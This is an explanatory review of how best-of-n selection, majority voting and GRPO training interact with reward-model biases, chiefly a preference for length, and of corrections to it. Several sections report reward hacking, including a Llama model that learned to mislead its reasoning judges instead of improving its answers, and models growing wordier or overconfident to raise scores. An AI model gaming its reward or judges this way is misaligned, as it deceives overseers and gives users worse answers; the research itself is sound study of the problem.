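Agrawal and colleagues set out to test a structured check, in which the checker had to quote the facts each solution relied on and confirm that every condition held. Letting the checker reason freely worked better on all three benchmarks, because the structured check too often approved none of the solutions. When the small model applied the same structured check to its own solutions, it did worse than the vote the check was supposed to improve. Universal self-consistency brought no statistically significant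 gain on any of the three benchmarks.

The reason is that the vote is already strong evidence. On grade-school maths, an answer with three votes is right 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1), while an answer with one vote is right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11 to 1). The odds for the majority answer are therefore about 32 times those for the minority answer. To justify choosing the minority answer, the checker must be more than 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. When one answer has two votes and two others have one each, the threshold falls to about 10. In a two-two tie, any useful evidence is enough.

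The small models approved their own right answers only 1.6 times as often as their wrong ones, which is far too low a ratio to overturn any majority. gpt-oss-120b's ratio was 47.5, but only 11.8 on competition maths. That is too low to overrule three votes out of four, but nearly all the verdicts that changed there involved closer splits.

Two things limit how far this result extends. The larger model had also helped vet half of the problems, although its advantage held on the other half. It might do even better by solving the problems itself, which would leave little reason to sample from the small model, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't test that.

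They also call the checker only when the four answers differ, which saves money but misses mistakes that all four share. If a model's open-ended answers are as similar as Qwen's were, the checker would rarely run. The reasoning about evidence still applies to prose, though nobody can calculate the odds. A knowledgeable judge might give enough reason to overrule a clear consensus, but a reward model that correlates only weakly with quality gives little.

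### What consensus discards

On a question where reasonable people disagree, a majority vote among samples makes the minority view much rarer. Suppose a model answers each person with a single sample, and advises 70% of them to buy a certain horse and 30% not to. If it instead drew 25 samples for each person and returned the majority's advice, only about 2% would be told not to buy. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that users get no sign that a choice was made, and that consensus selection further narrows a range of answers that instruction tuning has already narrowed.

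ModeX has a built-in problem with creative work because it relies on the assumption that good answers resemble each other and mistakes are outliers. That assumption is reasonable for a news summary, where the article determines most of the content, but an original story is also an outlier. Of 64 stories about a lighthouse keeper, the one most similar to the others is likely to have the most predictable plot.

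The same property makes agreement a good defence against rare mistakes. If one reply in 100 about the dog cites an invented noise law, a consensus rule will almost always discard it, because few other replies mention such a law. The rule will just as reliably discard a reply with a clever solution that no other reply contains.

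## What training on selected outputs does to a model

Selecting outputs by best-of-n or majority vote doesn't change the model, so a user who dislikes the selected answers can go back to single samples. But developers also train models on selected answers, which makes the model write more answers of that kind by default. The next round of selection then draws from the retrained model's answers, so the effect of even a weak preference in the selector can grow.

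### Fine-tuning on the picks

The simplest way to turn selection into training is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a typical version. The current model generates 32 answers to each prompt, and developers keep the one that a reward model scores highest. Once they have 2,048 of these answers, they train the model to make them more probable, then repeat the process with the new model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only this method in the early rounds of preference training for its Llama 2 chat models and later added reinforcement learning.

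Selection pressure multiplies with each round of selection. Suppose the model learned perfectly, so that a single sample from the new model was like the best of 16 from the old one. The best of 16 new samples would then be like the best of 256 old ones, and a third round would raise this to 4,096. Three rounds with 32 samples each would be like taking the best of 32,768 samples from the original model, a KL divergence of about 9.4 nats, which is nearly as much as in Gao and colleagues' largest experiment.

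Training on selected outputs makes rare flaws more dangerous. In the invented-law example, 1% of replies have the flaw, but 15% of best-of-16 picks do. A model that copied those picks perfectly would cite invented laws in 15% of its replies even without a selector, and 92% of the picks in the second round would have the flaw. Real fine-tuning copies its examples imperfectly, so the flaw could spread at a quite different rate.

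### How a weak preference for length grows

Suppose a typical answer has 200 words and about two thirds of answers have between 148 and 270, so the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of 0.3. The scorer adds a small bonus for length to its estimate of quality. The bonus is just big enough for the longer of two random answers to win 56.5% of the time, the rate at which people preferred the longer answer in *MTalk-Bench*. As in the earlier calculation, quality and length are independent and normally distributed, but length is now measured by its logarithm. In each round, developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring of 16 answers.

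The correlation between score and length is then 0.20. The best of 16 scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answers average 0.36 standard deviations longer than usual, or about 11%. If the new model's answers vary as much as the old model's did, each round of selection and training adds about another 11%.

| Rounds of training | Typical length if the longer answer wins 56.5% | Typical length if the longer answer wins 62.5% |
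|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 words | 200 words |
| 1 | 223 | 245 |
| 3 | 276 | 367 |
| 5 | 342 | 551 |
| 10 | 585 | 1,519 |

The last column uses the same bonus for length, but the answers vary only half as much in quality, so length determines more of the comparisons. A model whose answers have become more alike in quality could therefore grow wordier faster, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

The growth could also be slower. If the model copied each round's picks exactly, it would lose some of the variety that selection depends on, and after three rounds the typical answer would be about 249 words long instead of 276. A real scorer might also stop rewarding length beyond some point.

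Something like this has happened in real training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model learned from its own judgements of its answers for three rounds, and the answers got longer. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also reports three rounds of training, using eight answers per prompt and a separate reward model. The final model won 30.49% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, but only 24.17% after a correction for length. The corrected figure had risen over the rounds, so longer answers did not explain all of the improvement.

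Developers can also use this effect deliberately. *Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* (2024) describes a method that has a model extend its answers, keeps only those that grew by more than 20%, and trains the model on them before the next round.

### Learning from a whole group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that learns from weak answers as well as strong ones. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and many of the training studies below use it. One step works as follows:

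1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker, reward model or judge scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage become less probable. It limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and some versions also penalise KL divergence from a reference model.
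5. The updated model writes the next group.

The four replies about the dog, A to D, had reward-model scores of 0.8, 2.1, 3.4 and 1.2. Their average is 1.875 and their standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so their advantages are −1.08, +0.23, +1.53 and −0.68. Fine-tuning on the best reply would use only C, while GRPO also makes B slightly more likely and A and D less likely.

Only differences within the group count, so a reward model that overrates every answer equally does no harm. But dividing by the standard deviation can turn trivial differences in score into large advantages. Suppose four equally good replies score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 because each is a little longer than the last. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, about as large as those of the four very different replies above.

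Dropping this division also has a drawback, because a rare success then counts for less. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the division, a lone right answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for a right answer when half are right. Without the division, the figures are 0.94 and 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a rare success on a hard question could be valuable to learn from.

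*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on correct samples. GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher on the test questions than one round of fine-tuning. Two more rounds, each with samples from the newest model, narrowed the gap by 3.2 points. The remaining 7.7 points could come from several differences, since GRPO learned from failures, used a higher learning rate and more samples, and refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three. With frequent refreshing, any bias in the scorer can also compound many more times.

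### A reward for length alone

In 2023, most preference training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO derives. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD).

Answers got longer on all three datasets. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the rise within each bin. The rise within bins was only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

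They then replaced the reward model with a formula,

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer has the target length L and ignores what it says. The table shows how often AI judges preferred each method's answers to those of the original model, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
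| PPO with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length thus reproduced nearly all of the measured benefit of preference training. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may simply have favoured longer answers, but that can't explain all the results in the table. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-trained model did, yet those answers won 48% of the time, compared with 56% for the model's.

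Training for length must therefore have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetitive or strange text, so it reached the target by writing more descriptively. The results without the penalty fit this idea, since answers on WebGPT and RLCD became much longer and won less often. It is still unclear whether more description made the answers better, because judges can overrate detail as well as length, and no person compared these answers.

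In the WebGPT results, a weak preference for length also grew within a single round of training. People had preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of the training pairs. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, the longer answer gets the higher score about 76% of the time. After PPO, answers were 2.3 times as long. The reward model seems to have learned little from most pairs and to have relied on a minority of easy ones, where length usually predicted which answer people preferred. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue more generally that training amplifies features like wordiness because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

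### The 1,000 longest examples

The best case for length as a sign of useful training data comes from Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an AI model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these and compared it with the same model trained on LIMA, 1,000 examples that other researchers had curated by hand. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest examples in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA model in 28.3%, and the rest were ties.

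Zhao and colleagues ran several checks for judge bias:

- LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca answers, yet the LIMA model did worse.
- With another base model, they used prompts to bring the answers to similar lengths (184 tokens against 197 in one comparison). The judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples.
- For a refined version of their model, a higher limit on output length made the average answer 38% longer. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark barely changed, from 7.88% to 7.83%.
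- In 425 human judgements, people preferred the model trained on the longest examples to one trained on all 52,000 examples 71.0% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call it conclusive. They told the human raters to ignore length, but people can't easily do that, and the raters may share the judges' preference for longer answers. In another comparison, they prevented the rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, which forces a model to pad an answer it has already finished. The new model and the LIMA model wrote answers of similar length in the main comparison, but the new model's were a third longer on AlpacaEval. Still, the checks make it likely that the long examples taught the model something useful besides length.

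The 1,000 examples answer different instructions, many of which probably called for long answers, so choosing them also changed which tasks the model learned from. The result therefore doesn't mean that a selector should keep the longest of several answers to one prompt. Singhal and colleagues tested that rule directly by keeping the longest of eight samples, and it clearly helped on only one of their three tasks.

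So length can be a useful signal even when the evaluation is biased towards it, though a win rate alone doesn't show how much of the gain readers would notice.

### Longer answers without more thinking

Newer models usually reason before they answer, so training can lengthen the reasoning, the answer or both. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained. They mixed maths and science questions, which have known answers, with everyday requests such as writing and conversation. A 72-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to the everyday requests from −5 to 5.

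Without a length penalty, the answers to everyday requests quickly grew longer, while the thinking part stayed about the same length. Extra reasoning can earn a reward on a maths problem by leading to the right result, but for everyday requests, writing a longer answer may have been an easier way to get a higher score from the reward model than thinking more carefully.

A run on everyday requests alone went worse, even with a length penalty. After about 50 steps, the thinking and the answers became much longer without any real improvement in the reasoning, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. Length grew more steadily in the mixed runs with the penalty. Including everyday requests in the mix still raised the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, to 84.8%, from 71.5% with training on maths and science alone.

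Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, compared several sources of reward on a mixture of maths, programming, translation and chat tasks. In their method, RLAR, an AI agent chooses a reward model or writes a checking program to suit each task. The table shows average output lengths across all tasks.

| Source of the reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 153 | 1,064 |
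| GPT-5 as judge | 203 | 1,462 |
| RLAR | 142 | 986 |
| Scorers chosen by people for each task | 77 | 693 |
| A Skywork reward model | 147 | 845 |

Feng, Wang and colleagues say that models trained with the GPT-5 judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models trained with partly rule-based rewards. The lengths they list imply a bigger difference, with outputs 43% longer than RLAR's for Llama and 48% longer for Qwen. These outputs were also 33% and 37% longer, respectively, than those from the models before training.

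Training with the GPT-5 judge also produced the best chat scores, 71.3 for Llama and 78.3 for Qwen, compared with 67.0 and 74.8 for RLAR. But GPT-5 also graded the chat answers in the final test, so any bias toward long answers it had during training would have raised those scores too. Training with the Skywork model shortened outputs slightly for Llama and by about a fifth for Qwen, so a learned scorer doesn't always make a model wordier. Fein and colleagues likewise found that some recent reward models penalise long answers.

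### When a stronger judge is fooled too

A better judge might prevent this kind of exploitation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with a setup like the one Gao and colleagues used. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled answers to train smaller judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the rewards for GRPO training of three small language models, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models on 1,000 new prompts.

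With judges that didn't reason, the training judge's score climbed to nearly the maximum while the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, which is the usual pattern. Larger judges led to a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read the trained Llama model's outputs, they found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of giving users better answers. Its outputs also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard.

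This probably happened because the reasoning judges had learned from examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and so shared some of its weaknesses. Reasoning judges trained without those examples led to the usual rise and fall. The GPT-4.1 result is more worrying because it suggests that quite different judges can have the same weakness.

Testing judges on fixed answers didn't predict any of this. One judge without reasoning, which received grading guidelines from gpt-oss-120b, agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), but models trained with that judge still showed the fall. A fixed test uses answers that current models write, but training steers a model toward answers that the judge overrates.

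### Why wrong answers can grow even with an answer key

Training can lengthen answers even when a program marks them perfectly. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length in tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this favours long wrong answers over short ones.

Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, with one of each pair 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. The right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Dividing the advantage by length gives each token −0.01 in the short wrong answer but only −0.001 in the long one. Each token gets +0.01 in the short right answer and +0.001 in the long one. The division therefore encourages short right answers and long wrong ones.

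Other experiments show the same asymmetry. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than a similar method that used only right ones. In a small test on 100 grade-school maths questions, *R²PO* (2026) found that GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212.

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a fix called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on competition maths, using a small Qwen model. At first, answers got longer under both methods as the reward rose. They kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO after improvement had slowed, but their length levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers ended up much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

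When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with GRPO, responses grew steadily longer, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by length may explain part of the growth. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since answers also grew at first under Dr. GRPO. The researchers also found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although the PPO formula doesn't include it.

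Many developers have since changed the calculation. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), a version that gives every token in a group equal weight is widely adopted in training libraries. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists seven other methods that don't divide by length. Zeng, Huang and colleagues also used equal weights, so dividing by length can't explain why their models' everyday answers grew, and the reward model is a much more likely cause.

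The division by length may also be one reason why the shortest reasoning trace is so often right. Dinardi and colleagues attributed this pattern to training that spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, as the original GRPO does. If they are right, choosing the shortest trace should help less with models trained without that division. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the division and one without, and compare how much choosing the shortest trace improves each copy's accuracy.

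## Correcting for length, and where the pressure goes

Researchers can correct a preference for length when they evaluate finished models, when a reward model scores candidate answers, or when training updates the model. Each correction can reduce the effect of length, but the score may also overvalue other traits, such as a confident tone. A model that can no longer raise its score by writing more can still raise it through those traits.

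### Comparing models as if their answers were equally long

AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In 2024 the judge and the baseline were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and a model could easily win more often by padding its answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model for as much detail as possible, and its answers beat its own ordinary ones 64.3% of the time. When they asked it to be concise, its answers won only 22.9% of the time.

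Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It models the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer as

σ(q + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ),

where σ is again the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The number q is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is three standard deviations longer gets hardly more credit than one that is two longer. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline (γ), which affects some models' results more than others' (ψ).

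1. Estimate γ for each instruction from the judge's verdicts on every model on the leaderboard.
2. Keep those values and fit q, φ and ψ to the verdicts on one model.
3. Set the length term to zero and compute the probability of a win on each instruction.
4. Average these probabilities.

Suppose that, for some instruction, q contributes 0.2, length contributes 0.6 and the last term is zero. The judge then prefers the model's answer with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. Without the length term, that probability drops to σ(0.2), or 55%.

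The correction shrank the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the difference has a p-value of 0.07 and could be due to chance. Arena voters also somewhat prefer long answers, so the better agreement suggests that the judge overvalued length compared with people, not that length is worthless.

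The leaderboard included Samba-CoE both with and without best-of-16 selection. Selection raised its raw win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and made its answers 7% longer. Most of that gain remained after the correction for length, which reduced it from 5.2 points to 3.9.

Someone could game the correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the model's losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a small penalty on φ, which makes the fit explain results through q first, and the corrected rate fell to 12.2%.

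That penalty may cause trouble in the opposite case, when a model's answers are all long. If every answer is at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, tanh(Δ/s) is always between 0.96 and 1. The length term is then almost constant, as q is, so their effects can't be separated using the verdicts. Because the penalty favors using q, the fit will tend to attribute the effect of length to the model itself.

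D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, object that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. They suspect that AlpacaEval misled them about one of their own models, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average, and its length-controlled score rose by 6.99 points, the second-largest gain among their 20 training runs. On two versions of a benchmark with known answers, its average gains over training were only 0.49 and 2.73 points. They didn't confirm their suspicion by checking whether all its answers were longer than the baseline's. They propose prompting such a model for shorter answers to supply the missing comparisons.

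### Subtracting length from the score

Correcting a leaderboard doesn't change which answer a selector picks. For that, the correction has to go into the score itself. Post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang, Qiu and others published in 2025, does this without retraining the reward model:

corrected score = score − m(length),

where m(length) is the typical score of answers of about that length. The method estimates m by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many answers. An answer then gets credit only for scoring higher than others of its length.

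Subtracting the curve can create a length bias, because the curve mixes answers to different prompts while best-of-n compares answers to the same one. Suppose a reward model ignores length but scores essays higher than factual answers. Two factual answers of 20 and 40 words both score 1, and two essays of 420 and 440 words both score 5. A straight line through these four points rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting it takes about 0.2 points more from the longer answer in each pair, so a selector that had no length bias now always picks the shorter one.

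*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on five reward models, each used to choose among 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. When all everyday requests were pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The table instead shows the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Everyday requests: before → after | Grade-school maths: before → after |
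|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.048 | +0.297 → +0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RewardBench 2) | −0.061 → −0.099 | +0.030 → +0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 → −0.065 | +0.022 → +0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → +0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → +0.074 |

In seven of the ten cases, the correlation that matters for selection was larger after the correction. The four newer reward models now favoured short answers on everyday requests, as in the made-up example, and all five favoured long answers on maths. A likely reason for the maths result is that hard problems produce long answers with low scores, so the fitted curve slopes downwards and subtracting it raises the scores of long answers relative to short ones.

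Correcting the scores for length did only modest harm to the chosen answers. On everyday requests, picks made with the corrected scores won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the original picks. On maths, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, and the others' changed by less than a percentage point.

The correction that Fein and colleagues make inside the reward model did better in the same test. With that correction, though, one model's picks won only 46.2% of comparisons, a bigger loss than any under calibration. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers and ran calibration at an untuned setting, so the comparison deserves some caution. The gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations doesn't depend on which method is better.

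### Charging for length during training

In training, the simplest correction is a fixed price per token:

reward = score − λ × length.

The four replies about the barking dog show how much the choice of reply depends on λ. When λ is 0.1 points per word, C (keep a log, then call the council) still scores highest, with 0.8 points. When λ is 0.2 points per word, the four-word reply about earplugs scores highest.

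Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, object that a fixed length penalty lets a model earn reward for short answers, whether or not they are good. In their experiments, length collapsed and task performance fell at every value of λ they tried. Some methods avoid this by penalizing length only in correct answers, but advice and stories have no correct answers.

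Their own rule, GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), came out in March 2026. It divides the score instead of subtracting from it:

reward = score / (1 + α × length / average length),

where the average covers the group of answers that GRPO draws for the same prompt. With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its score, and one twice as long keeps 60%. An answer with a score of zero gets nothing for being short. Because the rule uses the group's own average, a prompt that needs long answers doesn't incur a heavier charge. Scores must not be negative, since dividing a negative score by a larger number would raise it, so Li and colleagues first squeeze the reward model's output into the range from 0 to 1.

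The chosen α is the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length would still earn at least the group's average reward in nearly every group. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode, trained with a Skywork reward model.

| Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
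| GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of answers, while GR³ scored slightly higher without lengthening them. On contest maths, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens per answer, against 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for GRPO. But GR³ lost 0.8 points on one coding benchmark.

Multiplication removes the reward for brevity only when the score is near zero, and open-ended answers rarely score that low. For example, one reply might score 0.80 with 300 words and another 0.76 with 100 words. Without a length rule, the first is above average, so training makes it more likely. With α = 0.3, their rewards become 0.55 and 0.66, so training discourages the better reply and encourages the worse one. The safeguard for choosing α doesn't prevent this because it protects a hypothetical reply with the top score and the average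 length of 200 words, which would earn 0.62, just above the average reward of 0.61.

### Letting quality set the direction

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often such reversals happen by applying GR³ with α = 0.3 to stored groups of answers and counting how many answers switched between encouraged and discouraged. The rate was 5.1% with a reward model's scores, 11.5% with a judge's overall grades and 18.6% with a judge following a rubric. When they reduced the same scores to pass or fail, the average rate fell from 11.7% to 0.3%. A rule that works well on maths, where answers pass or fail, can therefore cause many more reversals on tasks where most answers get similar, middling scores.

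Their alternative, published in September 2026, is QGLAS (Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping). It computes each answer's advantage from quality scores alone, and only then adds a bonus for brevity:

new advantage = advantage + λ × h.

The bonus goes only to answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of that favoured group. The number h grows with the shortfall and reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is half the average length or less. The strength λ depends on the scores:

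λ = S × [0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − S₊/S)],

where S is the distance from the 25th percentile of the group's scores to the top score, and S₊ is the distance between the best and worst favoured answers. When the favoured answers score almost the same, brevity counts for more. (This is the version without division by the standard deviation, which Weng and colleagues used, with their main settings.)

Of the four dog replies, only B (talk to the neighbour, 16 words) and C (26 words) have positive advantages, of 0.225 and 1.525. Their average length is 21 words, and B is 24% shorter than that, which gives h = 0.48. S is 2.3 and S₊ is 1.3, so λ is 0.99 and B's advantage rises to 0.70. C's advantage stays at 1.525, so C is still the most strongly encouraged. The earplugs reply gets no increase for being short, because its quality score was below average.

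Weng and colleagues trained two models on 13,000 open-ended prompts. Scores are averages over an instruction-following test and Arena-Hard's hard and creative-writing prompt sets.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality score alone | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
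| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

With answers about a third shorter, QGLAS kept essentially the whole gain from training, while GR³ kept 70% to 76% of it. QGLAS kept its advantage over GR³ when the Arena-Hard results were corrected for length and when a second judge graded the same answers. But with answers 46% shorter, QGLAS kept only 74% of Qwen's gain.

Reversals explain part of the difference. When Weng and colleagues ran GR³ again but ignored every answer whose direction had reversed, the share of the gain it kept rose from 76% to 87%. But a version of QGLAS with a constant λ never reversed a direction and kept 82%, so preserving the direction isn't enough by itself.

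The token counts include the models' reasoning, so they don't show how much shorter the answers became. "Quality" here means the reward model's score. If padding raises that score, QGLAS preserves the direction that padding sets. Training on the score alone cut GLM's result on the instruction-following test, which a program checks, from 53.0 to 40.1, while its judge-graded scores rose sharply. With QGLAS, the result was 39.0. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that repairing a bad quality score is a separate problem.

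### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues studied what else changes when a length correction works. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 600 steps on everyday prompts, using a Skywork reward model and a fixed length penalty of zero, four or eight points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | Before training | No price | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
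| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. On TriviaQA, the model had to answer factual questions in its own words and state how likely each answer was to be right. At the highest penalty, it claimed 84% confidence but was right 41% of the time. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

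Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" when a correction reduces one bias but optimization shifts to another feature that the score overvalues, and true quality stays the same or falls. In overcorrection, quality falls without such a shift. Their full scheme classifies outcomes by how quality and the other overvalued features change after a model has optimized the corrected score.

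| True quality | Other overvalued features don't change | Another one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A length penalty can overcorrect because it is too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. It can also overcorrect because the extra length contained useful content, such as C's advice to call the council if nothing changes in a month. Weakening the penalty in steps can show which is the cause. If no strength improves quality, the correction is removing something readers need.

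Penalizing length could plausibly shift the selection pressure toward confident wording. Phrases such as "as far as I know" take up tokens, and reward models tend to give them lower scores, so dropping them shortens a response and tends to raise its score. But the experiment supports the general warning better than it supports this mechanism. Stated confidence rose by four points while accuracy fell by 15, and nobody showed that the first change caused the second. The accuracy estimate at the highest length penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52, though that interval lies wholly below the one without a penalty. The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

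Penalising length could also push advice towards flattery and agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. After adjusting for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Telling people they were wrong apparently takes more explaining. In the training experiment, however, the model's tendency to give in when a user objected didn't change significantly.

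### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, measuring how often it prefers the better one or how strongly its scores correlate with length. Training then produces new answers, which depend on the model that developers start from.

Two models might write equally long answers, one because it repeats itself and the other because it includes warnings such as "noise rules differ between councils". If the same length correction leads the first to drop repetition and the second to drop warnings, only the first improves. Every test result is still the same for both, because the reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same.

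Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that share everything a fixed test could measure and differ only in the starting model. After training, one is a successful correction, one a contaminated success, one a bias substitution and one an overcorrection. Adding test answers, measuring more features or even knowing the true quality of every answer in the test doesn't help tell them apart.

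Tests of ranking also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but in training with a KL penalty this has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Plain best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the ranking.

The proof shows that fixed tests can't certify a correction, but they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which ten reward models' accuracy on a standard test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO training results.

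Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the answers that the corrected score actually leads to:

- Run best-of-n or a short training run with the original score and with the corrected one, and compare the outputs.
- Report the change in true quality, and also in length, confidence and agreement with the user, whichever of these the correction was aimed at.
- Repeat this with at least two starting models from different families.
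- Report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores.
- For best-of-n, measure any remaining length preference among answers to the same prompt.

They prove that knowing the change in quality and in the other features is enough to distinguish the outcomes. But the result covers only the listed features, so a model could still exploit something nobody thought to measure. It also requires a measure of true quality, which is easy to get for TriviaQA but not for advice or stories.

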